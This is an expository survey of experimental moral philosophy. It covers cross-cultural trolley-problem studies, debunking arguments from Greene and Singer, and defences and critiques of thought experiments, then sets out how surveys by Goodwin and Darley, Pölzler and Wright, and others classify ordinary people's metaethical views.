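Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas: Switch, Footbridge, and Thomson's variant in which the side track loops back. People in every country found the sacrifice most acceptable in Switch and least acceptable in Footbridge. But their overall willingness to sacrifice one person varied considerably between countries. It was lower where relational mobility is low, meaning that it is hard to leave one's friends and partners and find new ones.

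In most samples, about four-fifths of people accept pulling the lever and about half accept pushing the man, according to *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021). The study also found high acceptance of such sacrifices in a community of small-scale farmers in Nicaragua, so willingness to sacrifice one person to save five is not limited to rich, industrialized societies.

An experiment with rural Mayans found a difference that matters more to Foot's theory. In one story, someone saves five men from an oncoming truck by asking another man to cross the road in front of it. In the other, someone saves the five by not warning a man who is already about to cross. Westerners tend to judge the first act worse, which fits Foot's view that our duty not to injure is stricter than our duty to help, but the Mayan participants did not. If their answers reflect a real difference in outlook, not everyone draws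 the distinction that Foot used to explain the trolley cases.

### Singer, Greene and the man on the bridge

Some philosophers have used experiments to argue that one verdict is better than another. In 2001 Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned the brains of people thinking about cases such as Switch and Footbridge. *Fresh Air?* (Tersman 2007) summarizes the results. Footbridge produced more activity in areas associated with emotion, and Switch in areas associated with reasoning. The minority who approved of pushing the man took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome an automatic reaction.

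Singer, who had distrusted intuitions about cases since the 1970s, thought these findings supported him. For most of human history, he pointed out, people lived in small groups and could kill one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. Our ancestors therefore evolved a strong emotional reaction to that kind of violence. Nobody could divert a trolley until a century or two ago, so we have no such reaction to throwing a switch. His argument runs roughly as follows:

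1. We judge pushing the man more harshly than turning the trolley because pushing triggers an emotional reaction to close-range violence.
2. Whether a killing happens at close range makes no moral difference.
3. So our different verdicts on the two cases are a response to something that makes no moral difference.
4. Therefore the fact that a theory conflicts with these verdicts is no reason to reject it.

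The theory Singer had in mind was utilitarianism, which implies that you should push the man if that really is the only way to save the five. Greene likewise concluded that his results favor consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, over deontology, the view that some ways of bringing about a good outcome are wrong.

Selim Berker objected in 2009 that this kind of argument relies on a moral intuition of its own. No brain scan could show that distance is morally irrelevant. Premise 2 is a moral claim, and if we accept it, we do so by thinking about it in the ordinary way. Berker added that the scans then contribute very little to the argument. If we already know that distance is irrelevant and that people's verdicts depend on it, we have a reason to distrust those verdicts whichever part of the brain produces them.

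Singer can accept much of this. He objects to our ordinary reactions to particular cases, and he allows that some more reasoned moral judgments may escape the criticism. Most people who have thought about it, including most deontologists, would agree that killing someone with your hands is no worse in itself than killing them with a lever. But Singer can no longer claim that science has discredited intuitions but not his own principles. He is using one moral judgment to criticize another, as people already do in reflective equilibrium.

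Premise 1 is also only partly true. The Drop case removes the push but keeps everything else that philosophers usually think is wrong with Footbridge, since the victim's body still stops the boxcar. In the 2015 study, the average ratings were 5.3 for Push, 4.5 for Drop and 3.7 for Switch. Removing the physical contact eliminated about half the gap between Push and Switch. People may have judged Drop worse than Switch because it uses the victim as a means, and Singer would need a separate argument to show that this doesn't matter.

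Tersman considers whether the argument would be stronger without premise 2. A witness's testimony loses its force if we can explain it without supposing that it is true. After the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme was murdered, his widow picked a man out of a line-up. An appeal court acquitted him because she had already received information that pointed toward him. Similarly, if evolution explains our objection to pushing the man, whether or not pushing him is wrong, then our objection is no evidence that it is wrong.

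This version does not require any view about which features of an act matter, but it is hard to limit to Footbridge. Evolution may also explain why we care about saving more lives, and Tersman thinks the argument leads to doubts about rational argument in ethics generally. It then resembles Street's Darwinian dilemma and gives utilitarians no advantage over anyone else.

### Are philosophers' cases especially hard to judge?

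Edouard Machery, a philosopher who has surveyed the experimental literature, reaches a more limited conclusion than Street's. He thinks we can generally trust our judgments about ordinary situations, such as whether it is wrong to attack civilians with chemical weapons, but should suspend judgment about philosophers' imagined cases, because people judge cases of that kind badly. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, reports Machery's three main explanations for this. The cases are very unlike anything we have learned to judge. They also separate features that normally go together. For example, violence usually does more harm than good, but pushing the man saves four lives on balance. Finally, readers find it hard to ignore vivid details that are not supposed to matter.

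The violinist case is unusual and has the other two features as well. Letting people control their own bodies rarely leads to a death, but here it does. The kidnapping, the hospital bed and the violinist's fame could all affect readers who think they are responding only to a question about rights.

Klampfer (2018), in *Moral Thought-Experiments, Intuitions, and Heuristics*, denies that verdicts on imagined cases provide even weak evidence about morality. When pollsters ask Americans whether torturing suspected terrorists can be justified, we treat the answers as evidence of public opinion. Klampfer asks what justifies treating the answers as evidence about the morality of torture when a philosopher asks much the same question about a terrorist who has hidden a bomb.

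A verdict on an imagined case can be evidence of both what people think and what is right. Similarly, if you ask people on the street whether it is raining, you learn both what they think and what the weather is like. We trust their answers because we know how rain affects people standing in it. An objectivist needs a comparable reason to trust verdicts about torture. A subjectivist or cultural relativist can say that pollsters and philosophers are studying the same thing.

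Klampfer also complains that the results are rarely clear. In a BBC online survey of 65,000 people, 77 percent would throw the switch and 23 percent would not. In a survey of philosophers, 68 percent would throw it and 8 percent would not, while the rest were undecided or gave some other answer. All the respondents were judging the same act, which can't be permissible for 77 percent of them and wrong for the others unless some form of subjectivism or relativism is true. A drug trial, by contrast, can succeed even if the drug helps only some patients, because it may work better in some bodies than in others.

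Some respondents may still have learned something from the case. They may have judged better than others, as Kauppinen thinks trained philosophers usually do.

### Kauppinen's defense

Kauppinen accepts that philosophers did badly in the experiments but denies that the experiments tested the skill they have. When Thomson introduced Switch, her readers already knew the principle it was meant to test, that you may never do harm to prevent harm. They also knew why it was attractive and which other cases it seemed to explain. A participant in an online study reads one story after another without knowing what depends on the answer. Kauppinen thinks philosophers show their skill when they compare cases in the context of a theory, so their performance in such a study is weak evidence of how well they do in their own work. He adds that the researchers asked how bad each act was, while philosophers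 want to know whether it is permissible.

He also offers a less embarrassing explanation of the order effects. Both trolley cases involve a reason to save more people and a reason not to harm anyone against their will. Footbridge draws attention to the second reason, and someone who then turns to Switch gives it more weight than they otherwise would. They are still responding to real moral reasons, but weighing them badly. Philosophers can correct for this by comparing many different cases side by side, as Thomson and Kamm do. They can also rely less on weak intuitions, which order affects most. Jeff McMahan, for example, asks whether you may kill a careful driver who is about to hit you through no fault of their own. He thinks you may, but says that most people's intuitions about the case are too weak to test a theory.

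Other philosophers also check these verdicts. If you say that pushing the man is wrong but dropping him through a trapdoor is fine, they will ask why the difference matters, and they won't accept your answer merely because it seems right to you. It is unlikely that everyone who accepts turning the trolley does so because they heard about Switch before Footbridge.

These precautions are sensible, but there is little evidence yet that they work. Chess players find out about bad moves by losing games, but philosophers get no comparable feedback, and their colleagues may share their mistakes. Regina Rini has also pointed out to Kauppinen that people thinking about a theory are especially likely to be biased in its favor, and he agrees that this is a difficulty.

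Kauppinen predicts that verdicts will become steadier as the conditions of an experiment get closer to ordinary philosophical reflection. The 2015 study took a step in that direction by instructing participants to reflect, but this did not make their verdicts steadier. A better test would give philosophers a principle, the arguments for and against it, and several relevant cases, then vary the order. Kauppinen doubts that any experiment can measure expertise with cases, and suggests relying on our own judgment of other people's judgments. But someone who suspects that philosophers share the same mistakes has no reason to be satisfied with that.

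The ethicists' answers to the case with six options are also awkward for his claim that the verdict on Footbridge is strong and therefore stable, because acceptance of pushing rose by 23 percentage points. He thinks the option of dropping two people made pushing one look good by comparison, and he advises philosophers not to form intuitions about such complicated cases. This advice seems wise, but real decisions often involve more than two options.

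### From the imagined case to the real one

Even a stable and correct verdict may have little bearing on any situation that people actually face. The philosopher James Wilson applies to thought experiments the distinction scientists draw between internal and external validity. An experiment has internal validity if it supports a conclusion about the situation it creates, and external validity if that conclusion also holds elsewhere. A drug trial on healthy young men might show clearly that the drug lowers their blood pressure but still be a poor guide to its effect on elderly patients.

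Simplifying a story can make verdicts on it more reliable but less applicable to real cases. The ticking bomb case is the standard example. If torture is certain to reveal the bomb's location and save a million people, many readers conclude that torture is permissible. But as the legal scholar David Luban points out, readers have to assume that the authorities know an attack is imminent, have caught the right man, know that he knows where the bomb is, and have no other way to find it. Readers must also assume that he will talk in time. Klampfer adds that the story leaves out the need to train torturers in advance. A government that wants to be ready for such an emergency needs people who know how to torture a man without killing him or knocking him out.

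McMahan defends using an invented case about torture because it lets us concentrate on the feature we want to test, without the distracting associations and details of historical examples. That makes the case well suited to refuting the claim that torture is always wrong. But its simplifications remove most of what matters in deciding whether a government should legalize torture.

Jonathan Dancy has a more general objection. He thinks the moral importance of a feature depends on the rest of the situation, so an added detail can reverse a verdict. The pleasure an act would give someone usually counts in its favor, but a sadist's pleasure in watching a beating seems to make things worse. A story contains only the details its author mentions or implies, while a real situation has indefinitely many. According to Brun, Dancy concludes that whenever we argue from a story to a real case, we can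 either say only that the verdict carries over if there are no further relevant differences, or admit that any new fact about the real case might overturn it.

Thomson's argument about abortion is open to this objection. Her critics point to several differences between pregnancy and the violinist case, and we can't tell from the verdict about the violinist whether any of these differences would reverse it.

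There are two main replies. First, some philosophers reject Dancy's view of reasons and hold that features such as causing pain always count the same way, even if other considerations sometimes outweigh them. Second, Brun points out that an argument from analogy doesn't have to be conclusive. If a real case resembles the story in every way we can identify as relevant, the verdict on the story supports a similar conclusion about the real case, though we may have to withdraw that conclusion when we learn more. Similarly, doctors treat patients based on trials that included nobody exactly like them, and change the treatment if a patient reacts badly.

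Dancy's objection is also much less of a problem for refutations, because a counterexample to a principle about all cases doesn't have to resemble a real case.

Other critics complain that thought experiments force people to choose between artificial options. A driver in a real emergency would shout, brake, and try to save all six people. Brun also mentions the complaint that the trolley problem distracts from questions such as who was responsible for the track's safety. Philosophers usually reply that such critics are changing the subject. If you want to know whether the number of deaths matters, you have to consider a case in which somebody will die whatever you do.

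That reply is fair, but the list of options can itself affect the verdict. Thomson changed her mind about Switch when she considered a bystander who could turn the trolley onto himself, and the ethicists became more willing to push a man after seeing a list of worse alternatives. Anyone who wants to apply a verdict to a real emergency should first check whether it still holds when the people involved have more choices.

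Strangeness alone is a weaker objection, though Hare thought our intuitions were trained for ordinary life and had no authority over fantastic cases. Some fantastic questions are easy, and some realistic ones are very hard. If a person splits into two, and each of the results splits twice more, there are eight people, though nothing like this has ever happened. Most of us have no idea what to say about a real dispute over a dying parent's treatment, partly because we know too many of the details. Brun suggests that a strange scenario becomes unreliable when it removes something we need in order to answer. For example, it is hard to say what people would owe their children if children grew from seeds in the carpet, because so much of what we believe about parents depends on how children are actually born.

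Watching what people do in real emergencies would not avoid all these problems. In the discussion of Horvath and Wiegmann's study, one participant mentions research in which people who faced a trolley problem in virtual reality were more willing to sacrifice someone than people who only read about it. This suggests that written answers are an imperfect guide to behavior. But people often do what they believe is wrong, so their behavior is not a better test of their moral views than their written answers, let alone of whether those views are correct. As Pölzler and Paulo observe, it could be right to push the man even if nearly everybody refused to do it.

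### What an unstable verdict means on each position

For an objectivist, the order effect is a measurement error. Whether turning the trolley is slightly good or slightly bad can't depend on whether someone reads about it first or second. Averaging many measurements reduces error only if the errors go in different directions. If evolution has given everyone the same bias against close-range violence, a larger survey will still reproduce it. Objectivists should therefore give extra weight to verdicts that stay the same when the order, wording and options change, but not assume that all of them are true.

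Differences between cultures damage objectivism less directly. Kauppinen points out that Americans' political views predict whether they believe in climate change, but this doesn't make the belief unreliable in those who hold it. If the Mayan participants and the Westerners disagree about harmful omissions, the objectivist can say that one group has seen something the other has missed. But it is hard to say which group without simply relying on the verdicts of one's own group.

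A subjectivist can treat an unstable verdict as a sign that the person hasn't made up their mind. One researcher on the shark study replied to a reader who thought intuitions only reveal our commitments. He said bias is still a problem on that view because it can prevent us from finding out what our commitments are. His reply assumes that there is already a commitment to find. Some people may have a settled view about Switch that Footbridge temporarily obscures, but others may have none until they read the first story, in which case the experiment has helped create the attitude it was meant to measure.

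Expressivists face a similar question about plans, and they can't dismiss framing effects just because they don't believe in independent moral facts. In the disease problem, suppose you plan to choose the safe program if its result is described as 200 people being saved, and the risky program if the safe one's result is described as 400 people dying. If you know that both descriptions are true of the same situation, you can't follow both plans. You have a reason to give one of them up, even if nothing outside your own attitudes makes it the wrong one.

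A cultural relativist will also treat order effects as errors, since the order of two stories is not part of any society's moral code. But the relativist may expect differences between societies. If the Mayan participants' answers reflect their fundamental standards, harmful acts may be no worse than harmful omissions relative to those standards, but worse relative to ours. Some philosophers use such findings to argue for relativism. The trolley studies give this argument mixed support, because people in 42 countries ranked the three dilemmas in the same order, while people in the same country often disagree about Switch.

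Error theorists already believe that moral verdicts come from evolution, upbringing and emotion, not from contact with moral facts. Experiments in which irrelevant details change people's answers fit this explanation well. But people make predictable mistakes about probability too, and nobody concludes that there are no truths about probability. The experiments also concentrate on cases that divide people or leave them unsure. Error theorists most need to explain away verdicts such as that it is wrong to burn a person alive for light to read by, and none of the experiments suggests that changing the order of the cases would persuade anyone otherwise.

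## Classifying everyday ethical claims

People who agree that it is wrong to burn someone alive as a source of light can still disagree about what kind of claim they are making. One may think it states a fact that would hold no matter how anyone felt, while another thinks it only expresses our horror. Anyone who sorts everyday remarks by metaethical position, counting "that's wrong for me" as subjectivism and "it's wrong in our culture" as cultural relativism, has to decide what they are sorting.

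### Sentences, speakers and theories

You could classify a sentence by what it means, or a speaker by what they believe about morality. You could also ask which of the five theories is true. Suppose Maya says "Abortion is wrong" and adds, when a friend presses her, that morality is all relative. She believes some form of relativism. But a bishop uses the same sentence, and if it means the same thing when he says it, one account of its meaning has to fit both speakers. Maya could also be wrong about what her own moral words mean, just as most people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar.

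The meaning of Maya's sentence also doesn't determine which theory is true. Error theorists can agree with objectivists about what "Abortion is wrong" means and still deny that it is true. And if subjectivism is true, the bishop's claims depend on attitudes as much as Maya's do, even though he would strongly object to that idea.

The five positions are theories about moral claims in general, so a single remark can't be an instance of subjectivism, for example. In conversation, it usually makes more sense to classify what the speaker believes, though their wording is often poor evidence of that.

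### Three tests

Three questions help to find out what a speaker believes:

| | Disagreement test: can both sides be right? | Approval test: would the act still be wrong if everyone approved of it? | Truth test: is the claim the kind of thing that is true or false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivism | No | Yes | Yes |
| Simple subjectivism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cultural relativism | Only if they judge by different cultures' standards | No | Yes |
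| Error theory | No | No, and it isn't wrong now | Yes |
| Non-cognitivism | No, because neither side is right or wrong in the ordinary sense | A "yes" expresses one more attitude | No, or only in an undemanding sense |

Each test on its own will put some people in the wrong group. Pölzler (2018), in *How to Measure Moral Realism*, gives an example from the disagreement test. In one study, children heard that Sarah thinks it is okay to hit and kick other children and Sophie thinks it is wrong, and had to say whether only one of them was right. The researchers counted "only one" as an objectivist answer. But a picture showed the two girls face to face, so they seemed to belong to the same culture. A cultural relativist would then also say that only one of them is right. Pölzler proposes also asking about two people from different cultures.

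The approval test asks whether an act would still be wrong if everyone approved of it. In most cases, it separates objectivists from cultural relativists. It does not separate objectivists from Firth, who holds an ideal observer theory, or from Blackburn, who is a quasi-realist. Both can say that cruelty would still be wrong if everyone approved of it, so you would have to ask them what *makes* it wrong.

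The truth test does little more than separate non-cognitivists from everybody else. Pölzler points out that researchers have nevertheless treated "true" as an objectivist answer, although subjectivists also think that many moral claims are true.

### Six remarks

| Remark | The label it suggests | Somebody else who could say it |
|---|---|---|
| "That's wrong for me" | Subjectivism | An objectivist who has promised not to do it |
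| "It's wrong in our culture" | Cultural relativism | A guide explaining local customs to tourists |
| "Who's to say?" | Subjectivism or relativism | An objectivist who doesn't know the answer |
| "Abortion is wrong" | Objectivism | Almost anyone who opposes abortion |
| "Cheating, ugh" | Non-cognitivism | An objectivist whom cheating disgusts |
| "Nothing is really right or wrong" | Error theory | A relativist who means that no standard is the correct one |

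Suppose a recovering alcoholic turns down a glass of wine and says "That's wrong for me," but agrees with her friend that drinking it is fine for him. They don't disagree, because she is talking about her own drinking and he is talking about his, so the disagreement test can't show whether she is a subjectivist. The approval test is more useful here. If she says drinking would still be wrong for her even if she and everyone else came to approve of it, because she would end up in hospital, an objectivist can agree. A vegetarian who says "That's wrong for me" about meat, and adds that it would be fine if she stopped minding, is much closer to subjectivism. Another vegetarian may believe that nobody should eat meat and say "for me" only to keep dinner pleasant.

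"It's wrong in our culture" can be a report of what people condemn. A speaker who adds "and our culture is mistaken" has clearly made only a report. *Misunderstanding Metaethics* (Bush and Moss, 2020) gives an example of how the remark can also be true on an objectivist view. If it is wrong everywhere to insult people needlessly, then whether a certain gesture is wrong in a given place depends on whether people there find it insulting. The speaker is a cultural relativist only if they think the culture's standards make moral claims true in the first place.

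"Who's to say?" is neither true nor false because it is a question, but that does not make the speaker a non-cognitivist. They might mean that nobody knows the answer or that nobody has the authority to impose one, and an objectivist can accept both. They might also mean that there is no answer to know. Often the speaker only wants to end the argument and has no view about why it should end, in which case none of the five labels fits.

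"Abortion is wrong" has the plainest wording of the six and is the least informative about the speaker's metaethical view. All five positions are theories about sentences like this one, so you need to ask further questions to learn the speaker's view.

"Cheating, ugh" fails the truth test, but everybody agrees that "ugh" is neither true nor false. Non-cognitivism is the more surprising theory that "Cheating is wrong" works in a similar way. Someone who says "ugh" about cheating may also believe in a fact about cheating, just as someone who says it at a bad egg usually believes that the egg is bad.

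How to classify "Nothing is really right or wrong" depends on what the speaker means by "really". A speaker who still thinks it is wrong to burn a person alive to provide light is probably denying only that there is a single correct standard. If the speaker doesn't think it is wrong, the next question is whether they think it is permissible. A consistent error theorist will say that it isn't permissible either, whereas someone who answers "Yes, do what you like" has made a moral claim.

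### Where "God forbids it" belongs

On its own, "God forbids it" is a claim about what God has commanded, and an atheist will think it false. It becomes a metaethical claim only when the speaker uses it to explain why an act is wrong. Even then, the speaker may think God forbids cruelty because it is already wrong, which is an objectivist view. A speaker who thinks cruelty is wrong *because* God forbids it accepts divine command theory, and philosophers disagree about how to classify that theory.

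Divine command theory could be classed as subjectivism because it makes wrongness depend on a mind. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) class it as objectivism, which they call realism. They argue that God's mind is a special case because God is supposed to be perfect and to issue unchanging commands that apply to everyone. They add that most metaethicists require moral facts to be independent only of minds other than God's.

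This convention is reasonable, but it fits badly with the usual treatment of Firth. His ideal observer is also impartial and fully informed, and its approval holds for everybody, yet his theory makes wrongness depend on a stance. If that is enough to exclude his theory from objectivism, it is hard to see why divine command theory should be included just because it holds that the observer actually exists. The definition of stance-independence used here makes no exception for God or ideal observers, so it puts divine command theory closer to subjectivism. But the theory has little in common with "that's wrong for me", because someone who believes it will say that only one side of a moral disagreement can be right, and that murder would still be wrong if every human approved of it.

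Surveys suggest that explaining morality by God's will needs its own category. *Folk Moral Objectivism and Its Measure* found that answers to twenty questions about ethics fell into three groups, about whether moral truth is independent, universal, and divine. Pölzler and Wright found no significant correlation between explaining morality by God's will and believing in moral facts that are independent of everyone.

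### Goodwin and Darley's students

Philosophers have long assumed that ordinary people are objectivists. According to Sarkissian, in *Aspects of Folk Morality*, most metaethicists think that part of their job is to make sense of ordinary moral practice, in which they believe people treat morality as absolute. Psychologists had tested parts of this assumption on children and students by 2004, but Goodwin and Darley's *The psychology of meta-ethics* (2008) set the pattern for later research.

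Fifty Princeton undergraduates rated how strongly they agreed with 26 statements about ethics, social conventions, taste and plain fact, and said whether each was true, false or "an opinion or attitude". The experimenter then picked five statements that each student felt strongly about and told the student that somebody else had disagreed. The student had to say whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was mistaken.

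Goodwin and Darley combined the two answers into a scale from 1 to 3. A student scored 3 for calling a statement true or false and saying the other person was mistaken, and 1 for calling it an opinion and saying that neither person need be mistaken. The average scores were 2.91 for facts, 2.56 for ethics, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for taste. In a second experiment, with 76 people, the first question was whether there could be a correct answer, and ethics scored about as high as facts.

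Answers varied widely across statements and students. Sixty-one percent of the students called it true that robbing a bank to pay for a vacation is bad, but only 2 percent said the same of a statement that abortion is permissible, though on average they mildly agreed with it. Only 13 of the 50 gave the same kind of answer to all the ethical statements. Because the experimenter asked about disagreement only where a student felt strongly, the averages may also overstate how objectivist people are about the issues that divide them.

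The answers about conventions suggest a further problem. Eighty-six percent of the students answered "true" to a statement about driving on the left, and 80 percent did so for one about red lights. No ethical statement scored above 68 percent. Presumably the students did not believe that traffic rules hold regardless of what anyone thinks. They called the statements true because the rules exist, just as a cultural relativist calls a moral claim true because a culture accepts it.

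Later researchers studied what makes people's answers vary. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes a study in which people who were more open to new experiences were more likely to say that neither side had to be wrong. Goodwin and Darley found in 2012 that people gave more objectivist answers about an issue when they thought most others agreed about it. *Moral objectivism in cross cultural perspective* found that strength of opinion, agreement in society and age also affected the answers, with very similar patterns in China, Poland and Ecuador.

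Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism*, ran six studies that varied how similar the cultures of the disagreeing people were. Participants tended to say that one side must be wrong when both belonged to their own culture. They became more relativist when one side came from a warrior tribe or was an alien that cared only about making pentagons. Sousa, Allard and Piazza (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, defend the simpler view that people are objectivists about harmful acts they see as unjust. They found that participants assumed the distant strangers had not fully understood the act, which would mean those participants were not imagining a moral disagreement.

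By the late 2010s many psychologists had concluded that ordinary people are "metaethical pluralists", meaning they are objectivists about some issues, such as robbery, but not others, such as abortion.

### Six answers instead of two

Pölzler and Wright thought that earlier researchers had given people too few answers to choose from. They recruited 172 Americans: 98 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website and 74 students at the College of Charleston. The survey took about 45 minutes. It began by explaining the difference between moral claims and claims about the nature of morality, and then tested whether participants had understood. The researchers kept 117 participants and left out 55 who had failed attention checks, rushed, done badly on the tests of understanding, or given poor explanations of their answers, some of them copied from Wikipedia.

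In the "theory" task, participants chose among six descriptions of what people do when they call something right or wrong:

1. They state a fact that is independent of what anybody thinks.
2. They state a fact that depends on God's will.
3. They state a fact that depends on what most members of their culture think.
4. They state a fact that depends on what individuals think.
5. They try to state a fact, but there are no such facts.
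6. They express feelings or attitudes and do not try to state a fact.

Other tasks measured the same positions less directly. Participants chose a metaphor for moral facts, such as discoveries, divine commandments, cultural inventions or illusions. They said whether morality is most like science, religion, social convention, personal taste, superstition or exclamations such as "Yeah!" They also judged a disagreement between two people from the same culture about an unspecified act. Anyone who said that only one of the two was right then judged a disagreement between people from different cultures and, if they gave the same answer, one between people to whom God had given different commands.

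On average across these four abstract tasks, 77 percent of the answers were anti-objectivist. Participants also judged disagreements about up to ten concrete claims, such as whether men who violently punish their children are cruel, and 89 percent of those answers were anti-objectivist. Half of the participants gave almost only anti-objectivist answers, and nobody gave almost only objectivist ones.

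These totals include God's commands on the objectivist side. If you move them to the other side, the share of objectivist answers on the abstract tasks falls from 23 to 13 percent.

It is much harder to say which anti-objectivist position people held, because that depended on the task:

| Answer | Theory | Comparison | Metaphor | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent moral facts | 20% | 10% | 13% | 8% |
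| God's commands | 12% | 11% | 11% | 6% |
| Cultural relativism | 27% | 46% | 53% | 19% |
| Individual subjectivism | 7% | 28% | 19% | 47% |

Only 7 percent of participants chose individual subjectivism when the option stated that an act is wrong only if you yourself believe it is, but 47 percent chose it when the option was that "both people are right". Similarly, 30 percent chose non-cognitivism in the theory task, but only 3 percent did when the option was that morality is most like exclamations. Just 18 of the 117 participants chose the same position on all four tasks.

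Pölzler and Wright conclude that many people are "anti-realist pluralists", who think that moral truth depends partly on their own beliefs and partly on their culture's. This explains why people would move between subjectivism and relativism, but not why so many liked subjectivism in one form and rejected it in another. They may not have seen the two forms as the same view. "Both people are right" is a friendly thing to say about a disagreement, while "it's wrong only if I think so" sounds arrogant.

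Some features of the study may also have raised the anti-objectivist total. Four of the six options in the theory task were anti-objectivist, so people who picked at random would have chosen one of those about 67 percent of the time. The actual figure was 68 percent, which by itself is no evidence against objectivism. The participants were not all picking at random, however, since seven times as many chose non-cognitivism as chose error theory. Pölzler and Wright accept that the imbalance could be a problem, but reply that people had to explain their answers, and that in a separate study the disagreement task gave sensible results for science, conventions and taste.

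Only about 2 percent of the answers about racial discrimination were objectivist, which is hard to believe given that 79 percent of people in Goodwin and Darley's second experiment said there could be a correct answer about it. Part of the gap comes from relativists, who also think there is a correct answer. But Pölzler and Wright's sentence said that such discrimination is *not* wrong, so participants had to imagine a second person denying that it was not wrong, and some may have lost track of which person held which view.

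An error theorist might have trouble with the disagreement task too. One person says that what happened is morally bad, and the other says it is not. The answer meant for error theorists is that both are wrong. But an error theorist who takes "not bad" as simply a denial that it is bad would think the second person is right, since nothing is morally bad. They would answer that one person is right and the other wrong, give the same answer about the other two disagreements, and be classified as an objectivist.

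The study's best-supported finding is that earlier studies probably counted many relativists as objectivists. When Pölzler and Wright scored their own data the old way, counting as an objectivist everyone who said that only one of two people from the same culture was right, the objectivist share rose from 13 to 35 percent for the abstract disagreement and from 11 to 40 percent for the concrete ones.

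### Did people understand the question?

The disagreement test is a small thought experiment, and its results are useful only if participants imagine the scenario the researcher had in mind. Bush and Moss argue that most do not.

Goodwin and Darley asked participants why the other person disagreed with them, and excluded 7 of the 102 answers because the participant had plainly misunderstood. Bush and Moss reread 100 of these explanations and found that only about 41 percent clearly attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral outlook. Another 44 percent attributed it to something else, and 15 percent were unclear. One participant supposed that somebody who didn't condemn robbing a bank must be thinking of extreme circumstances. A person who reads the question this way can say that neither side is mistaken and still be an objectivist, because the two sides are judging different robberies.

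Even questions with no moral content produce odd results. The experimental philosopher James Beebe asked Americans about two people who disagree over whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday, and 45 percent said that both could be correct. He and his colleagues got similar results in Poland (48 percent), China (53 percent) and Ecuador (53 percent). Only 8 percent of Americans said this about a disagreement over whether New York is further north than Los Angeles. It is very unlikely that about half of these people think whether Caesar drank wine that day depends on your point of view. Bush and Moss suggest that people take "both could be correct" to mean that either of them might be, for all we know. A child in the study with Sarah and Sophie gave a similar answer about why a dog hadn't eaten, and explained that "there's no way to know for sure".

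This could also explain why people sound more relativist about abortion than about robbery. They are less sure about abortion and know that others disagree, so they are more reluctant to say that someone must be mistaken.

Asking people directly does not seem to help. Bush and Moss asked 57 Americans what it means to say that moral truth is objective. One researcher counted three answers as correct and the other none. About 40 percent of the participants gave nearly the opposite meaning, for example that everyone has a different view of what is moral. Others thought "objective" meant unbiased, which is a legitimate meaning of the word but not the one metaethicists intend.

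Bush and Moss set a demanding standard. They first accepted "it means it's a fact, not an opinion" as correct but then had doubts, because a relativist also believes in moral facts. They are right about relativists, but someone who gives this answer has understood something, and few people without training in philosophy could do much better. Their evidence is more convincing about answers that contradict objectivism outright than about answers that are only imprecise.

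Pölzler and Wright tried to prevent such misunderstandings by teaching people the distinctions first. This seems to have worked only partly. On the first attempt, 35 percent of the student participants could sort all 14 practice sentences into moral and metaethical ones. Some of the explanations that Pölzler and Wright quote as typical are also ambiguous. One participant wrote that morality depends on a person's opinion "and the culture they grew up in". That could equally be a theory of what makes moral claims true or an observation about where people get their moral beliefs, which every objectivist accepts. Bush and Moss add that more teaching makes it harder to learn what people thought beforehand.

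Answers in *Broad, subjective, relative*, a study of what people mean by "basic needs", show a similar tension. Participants mostly denied that basic needs are objective, yet they agreed that people can be mistaken about them. This is hard to explain if a person's needs are whatever that person believes they are.

### Relativism as a sign of tolerance

People may also use relativist remarks to signal tolerance rather than to state a theory. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, propose that "we can both be right" signals that the speaker will tolerate disagreement, while "one of us must be wrong" signals that the speaker won't. This would explain why people become more objectivist when most others agree with them, since they then have many allies to impress and few opponents to offend.

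In the first of five studies, 210 Americans read a survey answer by a man named John. In half the cases, John said that when people disagree about a moral issue, at most one answer is correct. In the other half, he said that each side can be correct by its own moral standards. People thought the relativist John was more tolerant and empathic, had a better character, and would make a better friend, neighbor or colleague. The second study confirmed this and also found that people saw objectivists as more serious about morality.

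But when the answers concerned particular issues, how people judged an objectivist or a relativist depended on whether that person shared their moral opinion. In the fourth study, participants tried to give answers that would make a good impression on someone, and their answers also depended on whether that person agreed with them.

These studies show that people treat relativism as a social signal and can adjust it when asked, but not that they usually choose their answers for this reason. In the fifth study, Moss and colleagues told participants that somebody who agreed or disagreed with them would evaluate them, and this didn't affect their answers. The researchers suggest that participants may not have cared enough about the evaluation, or that reputation has less influence than expected.

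The proposal still helps explain remarks such as "who's to say?" and "that's wrong for me", which a speaker can use to avoid an argument without having any theory of moral truth. It may also help explain why 47 percent said that both people were right, because that is the tolerant answer.

### Arguments that assume ordinary people are objectivists

Pölzler and Wright think their results undermine Enoch's argument from how morality appears, because most people don't seem to experience morality as independent of what anyone thinks. They say that appearances, if they count at all, support the view Enoch argues against.

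Objectivists can plausibly reply that their argument doesn't depend on what people say in surveys. David Brink, who defended it in the 1980s, said that he was not predicting the result of a Gallup poll. He meant the assumptions behind the way we argue and deliberate, which people may be unable to put into words. Enoch's joke about the child who hates spinach is meant to bring out such an assumption. A person could say in a survey that both sides of a moral disagreement are right and still find nothing funny in being glad not to have been raised to accept slavery. A psychologist could test Enoch's claim by telling people both stories and seeing which ones make them laugh.

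Pölzler and Wright answer that philosophers have offered hardly any evidence of these hidden assumptions except a few contested thought experiments. They also point out that the disagreement task is close to everyday life, and that its results barely changed in another study when they removed the explanations attached to each answer. This is less reassuring than they suggest, because if the explanations make no difference, many people may be reacting only to the words "both people are right".

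If Bush and Moss are correct, the surveys are not good evidence that people reject objectivism. But this does not support Enoch's premise, because people who have never formed a view about whether wrongness depends on anyone's attitudes don't experience it as independent either. In *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism*, Hopster (2019) accepts that the surveys don't match what metaethicists are interested in, but thinks the findings still challenge arguments for objectivism. That seems right. At the very least, philosophers can no longer state as common knowledge that ordinary people are objectivists.

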